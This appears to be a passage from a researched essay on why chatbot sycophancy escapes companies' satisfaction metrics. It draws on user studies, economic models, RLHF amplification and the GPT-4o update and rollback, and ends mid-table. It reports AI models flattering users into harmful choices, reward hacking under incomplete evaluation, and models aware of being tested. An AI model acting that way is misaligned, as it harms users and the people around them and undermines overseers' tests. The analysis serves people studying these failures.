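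This looks more like attachment than confidence in the chatbot's judgement. In the researchers' analysis, feeling understood accounted for about 59% of the shift towards seeking advice from AI, while greater certainty didn't explain it. The analysis only shows which measures moved together, so it can't prove that one caused the other. But a separate study of 391 people found a similar pattern after one conversation. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but no better for practical advice or new perspectives.

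The shift could matter because friends and family are often the people who would object to a bad plan. In another study, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). If they skip that conversation, they lose a chance to find out that the chatbot was wrong. However, the study measured only what people expected, and people in the three-week trial didn't spend less time with others.

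The effects in the trial are small. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be more satisfied with their social life than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size could add up across hundreds of millions of users, but few individuals would notice it.

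The result for social satisfaction is also less secure than the one for advice-seeking. The researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, one of many secondary outcomes, and testing many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. The figures of 5.51 and 5.70 compare the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so they don't show whether the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

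Three weeks may also be too short for trust to erode. Someone who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice might not regret it until much later, so many participants probably had no more feedback than those in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never saw the correct answers. In real life, users who grow suspicious can leave, which would give the company a reason to change its product. The trial can't show how many would leave, because participants received a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions.

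In a final study, 500 people each had a three-turn conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. Everyone made their choice before they could have acted on any of the advice.

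## How do the missing costs bias a release decision?

A company that treated that last comparison as a release test would have shipped the sycophantic chatbot. To see what such a decision leaves out, write the value of an update, relative to the model it would replace, as

$$V = G - R - U$$

where *G* is the measured gain, *R* is the extra cost that the company's metrics record, and *U* is the extra cost that they don't. A company that adds up only what it has measured gets *G* − *R*. That equals *V* only if *U* is zero, so leaving out the last term has the same effect as assuming that there is no unrecorded harm, even if everyone involved suspects that there is some.

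### A gain of 20 and a loss of 50

Suppose that, in every 1,000 conversations, an update brings users 20 units of extra satisfaction and causes one extra harm of 50 units, such as a rash resignation. (The figures are invented.) The update's true value is 20 − 50 = −30. If the metrics record a share *s* of the harm, the company measures 20 − 50*s*, which is positive whenever *s* is below 40%.

| Share of the harm recorded | Value the company sees (true value −30) | Harms that would make an update bad but leave it looking good |
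|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | Anything above 20 |
| 10% | +15 | 20 to 200 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 to 50 |
| 80% | −20 | 20 to 25 |

The last column keeps the gain at 20 and varies the size of the harm. An update does more harm than good once the harm exceeds 20, but it still appears beneficial until the recorded harm reaches 20. Recording more of the harm therefore reduces mistakes, even when much of it is still missed. A company that records 80% of the harm would wrongly ship an update only when the harm slightly exceeds the gain, so the mistake would do little net harm.

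Clicks probably record a very small share of the loss, even when the harmed user complains. Suppose the 20 units are 20 extra thumbs-ups, and the woman who resigned clicks thumbs-down. The company counts her 50-unit loss as one click, the same as a thumbs-down on a dull joke, so *s* is 2%. If she never complains and comes back for help with job applications, her visits add to the measured gain and *s* is negative.

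Nobody has a common scale for satisfaction and lost jobs, so no company could fill in these numbers exactly. But it doesn't need an exact figure for *U*. It only needs to judge whether *U* is larger than *G* − *R*, and for a small measured gain, a rough estimate might be enough. (The formula also omits unrecorded benefits, which would count in the update's favour.)

### Why a bigger test recovers only some of the cost

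Some harms are missing from a test because they are rare. In the Claude data, users voiced regret about an action in 0.018% of conversations. Suppose an update doubled that to 0.036%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need this many conversations with each version:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 131{,}000$$

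Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and chance of detection. At this sample size, the company would expect about 24 regretted actions with the old model and 47 with the new one. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 8, so a gap this large would usually stand out. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more conversations, about 436,000 per version for a rise of 50% and about 2.4 million per version for a rise of 20%.

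A company can detect a preference much sooner. If users favour the new model by 52% to 48%, about 4,900 side-by-side comparisons would show it with the same reliability. In 4,900 conversations, the old model would lead to about one regretted action and a model with double the rate about two, so a test of that size would provide almost no evidence of the increase.

A large company has enough conversations to solve this problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on its April 2025 update, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a test on 1% of them would include five million people. Labelling is harder, because a person or a classifier has to check each conversation for signs of regret. If a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, the false alarms would nearly triple the required sample, to about 373,000 per version. A real test would need more,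 because the calculation treats every conversation as independent, and several conversations with the same unhappy user provide less information than the same number with different people. Even with 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues could only place the true rate of voiced regret between 0.016% and 0.021%.

The effort may still be worthwhile, because a rare harm can affect many people. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week and the Claude rate applied, doubling it would add 90,000 regretted actions a week.

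Making a test larger does not help detect harms that occur after it ends, go unreported or fall on other people. If an update increases only these harms, the records for the old and new versions will differ only by chance. At the 5% significance level, the test would then find a significant difference 5% of the time, regardless of how many conversations it included.

More data can make the decision worse. In the invented example, a small test with no record of the harm might estimate the update's value at 20, give or take 25, and a cautious company might hesitate. A huge test that also missed the harm would estimate it at 20, give or take 1. The company would then be confident that the update is an improvement, although its true value is still −30.

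Sycophancy might also make its own effects harder to detect. A company can compare two versions by counting how many users voice regret only if the same share of harmed users speak up under both. If an update doubled the number of regretted actions but persuaded half of the users who took them that somebody else was to blame, the company would count as many regrets as before. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but some users kept their false beliefs and still approved of Claude, which suggests that it could.

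### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

The bias can accumulate across release decisions because companies update their models repeatedly and use some of the same signals in training. Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide tests.

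Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and work done without care is worth nothing. The contractor has limited attention and doesn't mind working up to a certain point. For a fixed wage, he will divide his attention however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on speed earns him extra money, so he moves all his attention to speed and finishes on time, but the work is worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, however accurately the homeowner can measure punctuality.

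The result is extreme because the model assumes that speed and care compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if doing one task makes another easier, there is more reason to reward the measurable one. Both situations probably occur with chatbots. Rewarding thumbs-ups for code is likely to improve the code, because users can run it and usually dislike code that fails. But when a woman asks whether to send an angry letter, the reply that pleases her most may be the opposite of the one that would help her.

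Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI training and use sycophancy as one of their examples. They treat a model's limited computation as the equivalent of the contractor's attention. For each quality that matters in an answer, such as accuracy, they compare the weight that training gives it with its true worth:

$$D = \lambda\,\frac{r}{w} + (1-\lambda)$$

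Here *w* is the quality's true worth, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and *λ* is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. A quality that nobody evaluates has *r* = 0 and therefore the lowest possible *D*.

Suppose that accuracy, satisfaction and later consequences matter equally, and that *λ* is 0.6. Suppose also that raters give satisfaction one and a half times the weight it deserves, accuracy half, and later consequences none. *D* is then 1.3 for satisfaction, 0.7 for accuracy and 0.4 for consequences. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal is to split effort equally. In the trained model, 72% of the effort instead goes to satisfaction, 21% to accuracy and 7% to consequences. Total quality is only about 9% below the ideal, but the quality of the consequences is 55% below it.

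Much of the distortion that Wang and Huang call inevitable follows from their assumptions that effort is fixed and that unevaluated qualities get less weight. Their claim that any quality with a *D* above 1 gets more effort than it should is also too strong. If the three values were 1.1, 3 and 0.4, the first quality would get only 12% of the effort. Computation is also an awkward stand-in for attention. Telling the woman to wait until morning takes no more computation than telling her to send the letter. The two answers compete because the chatbot can't sensibly give both.

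### Early gains, later losses

An incomplete measure can work well for a while before it starts to do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, but users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to increase only the first two, which are easier to measure.

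In the table, each measured quality starts at 1 and each unmeasured quality starts at 7, and no quality can fall below zero.

| Stage | Measured qualities | Unmeasured qualities | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 + 1 = 2 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 14.1 |

The measured score rises throughout, while the true total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. Someone watching only the score could not tell when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true total can end up as low as you like if the system keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete measure. This requires that the unmeasured qualities can fall far enough and that no achievable improvement in the measured ones can make up for the loss.

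Even if user ratings have served a company well, they may therefore be a poor guide to its next update. The first rounds of training on thumbs-downs might remove wrong or useless answers. Once most of those are gone, flattery might be one of the few ways left to raise the score. The theorem can't show how close any real chatbot is to that point, and a company that stops early or changes its measure might never reach it.

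### When selection doesn't favour flattery

Training on human preferences increases sycophancy only under certain conditions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out these conditions for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If the training is gentle, agreement with that belief increases when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

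In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another. If every round of training is equally strong, each one multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor. If the model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time and the factor is 1.5, it will agree 27% of the time after one round and 65% after five. A factor below 1 would make the model agree less often. A factor of exactly 1 would change nothing, which is roughly what Sharma and colleagues found with a preference model that also rewarded honesty.

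Average scores are a less reliable guide when training is intense, because the highest-scoring answers then matter most. A few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if answers that correct the user score better on average. Training also has very little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that answers agreeing with the user often scored higher, and that these score gaps predicted which way the model's behaviour would change. They didn't study validation of a user's conduct, where there is no correct answer to compare with.

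Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. Suppose a company builds ten versions of an update that vary equally and independently in real quality and in sycophancy, and users' ratings rise equally with both. The top-rated version will, on average, be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and sycophancy. If the company builds the next ten versions from the winner, with the same spread, both rise by another 1.1 on average. After five updates, sycophancy would be more than five standard deviations above where it started, even though every release improved real quality.

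### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones the users preferred (republished in Mint as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*). People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big increases in ChatGPT's daily users.

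OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of the chatbot's memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it generally did.

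Training on thumbs ratings also made OpenAI's release test less independent, because thumbs ratings were among the metrics in its A/B tests. If the model had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering people, this would have counted as a success in the tests.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it required before a release tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, so they weren't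 designed to catch a chatbot that was too nice to ordinary users.

The only evidence against HH came from people who had spent time talking to it. OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's worries never reached the formal test reports, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does.

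OpenAI launched the update anyway, based on the user tests, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had given the company a reason to think that *U* was above zero, but no number to compare with the measured gain.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

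OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly through user feedback. Its quick reversal is evidence that users can recognise flattery and that companies sometimes hear about its harms. But the complaints were about flaws that users could see in the answers without acting on them, such as the absurd praise for the cereal café. The episode therefore shows that a company can learn quickly about flattery that annoys or amuses people, but provides little evidence about harms that take months to appear. OpenAI has published no estimate of the harm that HH did while it was live.

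It is also unclear why the test users liked a model that so many others mocked a few days later. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may have been too few to affect the averages much. Or the flattery may have become obvious only when people compared conversations online and began baiting the chatbot into sillier praise. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say how large the preference for HH was. HH may also have won partly because it was better at other things, so the tests don't show how many of its votes were due to flattery.

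The version that OpenAI restored is stronger evidence that satisfaction metrics can miss a problem. That version, a late-March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. He and other leaders had already received a wave of emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company withdrew the version that users were mocking, and hundreds of millions of people went back to one that flattered them less conspicuously. GG remained ChatGPT's default until August.

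## Do unmeasured benefits offset the unmeasured costs?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users demanded it back. They evidently valued something about it, and the company's metrics may have missed part of that value. The bias model subtracts an unrecorded harm *U* but doesn't add an unrecorded benefit *B*. With both included, a company that relies on its metrics misjudges an update by *B* − *U*, which could be zero or even positive, favouring the sycophantic version.

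A defender of agreeable chatbots can make a good case that *B* is large. A widower might ask whether his wife would have lived if he had made her see a doctor sooner. Nobody knows, but the chatbot assures him that it would have made no difference. He has no decision left to get wrong, and the comfort may last for years. Other users might admit to a drinking problem that they would hide from a sterner listener, finish a thesis they had meant to abandon, or stop ringing a tired sister at midnight. Like the costs, these benefits come late or fall on other people. The research may also be skewed towards harm. For their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical validation could be harmful. That is a sensible way to look for harm, but it can't show the balance of benefits and costs across all conversations.

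A benefit belongs in *B* only if the ratings did not capture it and an honest answer, given just as warmly, would not have provided it. The relief the widower feels when he clicks thumbs-up doesn't count, because it is already part of the measured gain.

### Warmth without agreement

The best evidence of a benefit concerns comfort. In the single-conversation study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot scored about half a standard deviation higher than the neutral one on emotional support (*d* = 0.54), and the gap was larger for recognising people's strengths (*d* = 0.73). Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so a friendlier manner probably doesn't explain these differences. But the neutral chatbot offered no validation, presumably even when users deserved it, so the study shows that affirmation comforts people, but not that it has to be unwarranted to do so.

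Participants gave those ratings right after the conversation, so a thumbs-up rating at that point would also have captured the comfort. Later benefits are harder to find. In the three-week trial, people felt better after sessions with the sycophantic chatbot, but it did no more for their emotional well-being than the other chatbots did. It also made no detectable difference to how well they thought other people understood them.

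Some users appreciate sycophantic answers. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 10% of the discussions of ChatGPT were positive about its sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern. One user who works in mental health liked GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek help. Seeking help often does take courage, so a candid chatbot could say so too.

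Companies may find warmth and agreement harder to separate in practice. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* (16 July 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that optimising for satisfaction may bias models towards agreement. But Meng warned that reducing sycophancy could also make AI seem less empathetic and less usable, according to excerpts in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Meng also questioned the human benchmark in Cheng and colleagues' study, because people flatter one another in real life and top-rated online comments may make them look more candid than they are.

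Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue that the right benchmark depends on the role an AI plays. They had compared AI with uninvolved outsiders because people often see it as neutral and objective. They added that a warm style did not account for the effects they found. Their reply answers the worry about the benchmark better than the worry about empathy, because it doesn't show that users would still find a model warm once it disagreed with them. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which models tuned for warmth became more sycophantic and less reliable.

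People may also confide more in a listener who seems accepting. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Skjuve and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that its accepting, non-judgemental manner was important to how those relationships developed. But a chatbot can hear about someone's drinking without judging her or agreeing that the drinking is harmless.

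Disclosure also helps only if the chatbot responds to it well, and even a much-loved model may overlook what a user tells it. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, had a language model grade how three OpenAI models handled scripted emotional conversations. In one script, a minor discloses self-harm. The much-loved GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis during the early disclosures, while the newer GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

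Flattery can certainly keep people working. One ChatGPT user quoted in *User Detection* felt sure that a project would succeed because of the chatbot's praise, then lost all motivation on learning that the praise was a design choice. Whether such persistence is a benefit depends on the project. Suppose that 100 people are about to give up. If they carry on, 30 of them will succeed, which is worth 10 units each, and 70 will waste effort worth 4 units each. (The figures are invented, and everyone follows the advice.)

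| Adviser | Successes | Wasted efforts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, so everyone gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages everyone | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Judges half of the projects correctly | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Judges 80% of the projects correctly | 24 | 14 | 184 |

Indiscriminate encouragement does better than silence or a critic who guesses, but far worse than a competent adviser. If a success were worth 20 units, the candid adviser would have to judge more than 68% of projects correctly to do better than the flatterer. The objection is therefore strongest for projects that are unlikely to succeed but would bring large benefits, because few advisers are that accurate about them. Even then, a candid adviser could say that a project will probably fail but is still worth trying.

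Friends and relatives might also benefit from hearing fewer of a user's worries if the user takes them to a chatbot instead. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users felt they had talked enough after sycophantic conversations, and this feeling was slightly stronger when their usual confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. The researchers asked only the users, so the study can't show whether a worn-out confidant would welcome hearing less.

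Most of the remaining benefits are like the widower's, where an untruth comforts someone who has no decision left to make. The unrecorded harm in such cases is probably small, and *B* may well exceed it. The possible harm is much larger when a user is about to resign or break with her sister, and a kind but candid answer could keep much of the comfort. Satisfaction metrics may therefore undervalue flattery in some conversations and overvalue it in others. The two errors probably don't cancel, but these studies can't establish the overall balance.

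### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. The next day Sam Altman conceded that the company had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025). He promised to let paying subscribers use it again, and the model returned within a week, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports.

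OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it, despite a second wave of protest. In its 29 January announcement, the company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had since adjusted the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

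Altman's concession is good evidence that a company can overlook a benefit. Some users described benefits that would have lasted long after they rated any single answer. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

It is much less clear how far people were defending sycophancy. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and had GPT-4o mini classify them, with some posts counted under two reasons. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first days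 of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it for work. Lai argues that the sudden loss of choice turned private grievances into a campaign about rights. People are unlikely to write that they missed being agreed with when they were wrong, so the posts can't rule out that motive.

Many protesters said the newer models lacked empathy, but all three models in Keeman and Keeman's tests averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy. The protesters may still be right, because the scoring tool appears to belong to the researchers' own company, and every model had instructions to be warm, which could have hidden a difference that ChatGPT users noticed.

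The scale of the protest doesn't measure the size of the benefit either. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, or roughly one for every 110,000 users. Many others may have missed GPT-4o without posting about it. The 0.1% figure could also understate demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back for paying subscribers and most users may have been unable to choose it. Distress at losing a chatbot could reflect how much it had helped someone, how dependent they had become, or both.

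The protests also came only from people who thought the model was good for them, so, like thumbs-up ratings, they didn't capture harm to anyone else. A man who left his wife because GPT-4o took his side might have joined the campaign, but his wife would not have known there was anything to campaign against.

### What adults may choose

Someone who asks for a pep talk before a job interview knows what she is getting, and refusing her would be overbearing. Adults may prefer validation to criticism and are entitled to act on that preference. In its January statement, OpenAI cited the principle of "treating adults like adults" to describe a planned version of ChatGPT for over-18s, not to defend flattery.

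This is a sound reply when a user knowingly accepts a risk to herself. If she wants to hear that her novel is wonderful, and accepts that she may send it to publishers too soon, the company has no good reason to overrule her. But she can't accept a risk she doesn't know about, and many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues thought the flattering chatbot was objective. Recognising the flattery may not be enough to protect her, since Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic answers still affect users who recognise them. She also can't accept risks on her sister's behalf.

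Respecting people's choices also means giving candour to adults who want it. About 8% of the discussions in *User Detection* concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic, though some users felt that such settings made it less intelligent. Autonomy is a reason to let people ask for encouragement, but not to give unannounced flattery to everyone who asks for advice.

### Will disappointed users leave?

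If bad advice drives customers away, a company that tracks retention already has a reason to avoid giving it. Some users do leave. *User Detection* quotes one who switched to Grok, a rival chatbot, and another who stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the less sycophantic models scored higher on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard based on users' votes. This might also suggest that the market rewards candour, but the researchers use the score as a proxy for capability, and a capable model could win votes despite its candour. They expect companies to have little incentive to eliminate sycophancy, because it keeps users engaged.

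Retention would also greatly understate the harm. Suppose 100 users each lose $1,000 by following flattering advice. Thirty discover that the advice was bad, 15 of those blame the chatbot, and five of those cancel subscriptions that would each have earned the company $100 in profit. The company loses $500, while its users lose $100,000. Even if all 100 discovered the error and left, the company would lose only $10,000, because each departure costs it the profit on one subscription, however much the user lost.

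Users who never learn of an error have no reason to cancel their subscriptions. Someone who still believes the chatbot's theory about her scheming colleagues may even become more loyal. People outside the conversation have no subscription to cancel, and flattery that harms them can improve retention. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made participants less willing to apologise and keener to return.

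In August 2025, customer pressure worked against reducing sycophancy. Paying users made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o, although the company had described GPT-5 as less sycophantic.

### Too much contradiction

Training a model to resist users may also make it resist them when they are right. Suppose users make 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. An update cuts the share of false claims the model accepts from 50% to 20%, which prevents 60 errors. If it also cuts the share of true claims the model accepts from 95% to 85%, it adds 80 false disagreements. The update is then an improvement only if a false agreement does more damage, on average, than a false disagreement.

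Current models show signs of this problem. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. For half of the questions, the model's own answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks far less sycophantic. But when the same suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

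Opus might simply have been more confident in its answers, so the researchers also compared each model with and without instructions not to defer to users. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less likely to follow reliable sources.

Developers may be able to reduce this tradeoff. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy can also suppress its ability to correct itself, but that the size of this effect depends on how much the model may write before answering. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested a training method on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. The three models trained this way accepted valid corrections from users between 65% and 80% of the time, while still resisting sycophancy well. Both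 papers concern questions with a right answer, and questions about resignations and family quarrels usually don't have one.

Ratings probably capture more of the harm from needless contradiction than from flattery, because users tend to notice contradiction at once and dislike it. OpenAI's January statement lists "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the problems that users had raised. Ratings miss the harm when the contradiction is persuasive. If a chatbot talks a woman out of leaving a job that is making her ill, she may thank it for its honesty and never learn how much better the next job would have been. Her family would be harmed too, and a company that counted only how often its model disagreed with users would record an improvement.

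## How can a release decision allow for costs that arrive after it?

A company can count how often a model disagrees with its users in an afternoon, though this is a crude check. Finding out who lost a job or fell out with a relative takes months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released a major update roughly every ten weeks. Slow measurements will therefore seldom arrive in time to decide whether to keep the update they measure, but they can still show whether the quick measurements are reliable.

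The table sets out six ways of looking for the costs that ratings miss, roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

| Method | When the result arrives | Costs that come later | Costs the user never discovers | Costs to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy test | Before release | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Simulated outcomes | Before release | Yes, if the simulation is realistic | Yes, if the simulation includes them | Only if the rater counts them |
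| Follow-up survey | Weeks or months after the advice | Yes | No | Only as far as the user knows and cares |
| Long-running holdout group | Months or years after release | Yes, if the company asks | Only with outside records | Only if the company studies other people too |
| Regret classifier | When the user comes back | Some | No | Rarely |
| Judgement by the other party | Weeks or months after the advice | Some | Some | Yes |

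### Before the release

A sycophancy test measures a model's answers without tracking their consequences. The stance-reversal test by Jiang and colleagues shows how few resources this can take. They asked each model 30 times about each of 600 everyday topics, such as cleaning up after pets. If at least 80% of the model's answers on a topic agreed, they asked another 30 times with the user preferring the opposite view. Excluding a repeat check, the test needs at most 36,000 short answers per model and no human participants.

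The test doesn't measure consequences, so its result doesn't depend on whether they come late or fall on someone else. But it also gives a reversal about shopping the same weight as one about quitting a job, and some reversals may be good advice. Jiang and colleagues argue that a bare preference adds no relevant information, so a reversal can only be sycophancy. This seems too strong for personal choices, since a woman's wish to study part-time is a reason to think it would suit her. The models reversed most often on education (39%) and least often on the environment (7%), as one would expect if part of the score reflected ordinary respect for people's tastes. A company that drove the score to zero might produce a model that ignores what its users want.

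Tests also lose value once developers train against them, because a model can learn the test questions without changing how it treats a furious employee. A model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest flagship model, warns that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh that result alongside the evidence on "evaluation awareness".

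Ratings can reflect consequences more closely if raters see simulated outcomes. In the method that Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers, the rater sees a simulation of what happened next before judging the chatbot. The method also improved results for simulated customers choosing restaurants and students choosing courses. It needs only computing time, and Liang and colleagues generated 11,000 comparisons for each of the three tasks.

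The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying about a television. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator therefore give the chatbot no incentive to distort anything.

That protection is incomplete because the chatbot can't persuade the simulator to predict a better outcome, but it can learn which decisions the simulator overrates. If simulated employers forgive insulting resignation letters more readily than real ones do, training will reward a chatbot for telling people to send them. In the shop example, a table of product features determines what the customer gets, but for the woman with the letter, the simulator would have only the same one-sided account of her manager that the chatbot has. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture situations with many stages, and leaving a job has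 many stages.

A simulation can include costs that the real user would never see, such as the phone call between her old manager and the employer who turned her down. It could also include the colleagues' extra work, and a company could ask a simulated colleague for a rating. But that rating would only be a language model's guess about how colleagues feel.

### After the advice

A company can find out how advice turned out by asking the people who received it. Anthropic has suggested interviewing users, and the British trial of GPT-4o's personal advice showed that researchers can follow up more than 2,000 people. Suppose 10% of people who ask an ordinary model about a major decision later regret what they did, and a more sycophantic model raises this to 12%. By the formula used earlier for voiced regret, a company would need about 3,800 completed surveys per version to have an 80% chance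 of detecting the difference. If one person in ten replies, it must invite 38,000 people per version. Surveying people is still much more efficient than waiting for them to voice regret unprompted, since detecting even a doubling of that regret takes about 131,000 conversations per version.

Survey respondents can't report what they don't know, and a user may blame her manager for something the chatbot encouraged. Low response rates distort the comparison less if the same kinds of people reply under both versions of the chatbot. However, if flattered users feel more loyal to the product and are more willing to fill in its surveys, the results will favour the sycophantic version.

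Companies can wait longer for delayed costs to appear by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about such experiments. Most companies' tests last two weeks or less, but at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more.

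The experts think, from experience, that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right, which is a challenge to concerns about delayed harm. Netflix researchers compared the two-week and two-month results of 200 A/B tests and found that both would have led to the same launch decision in 95% of cases. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

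The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, and one of them is the quality of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
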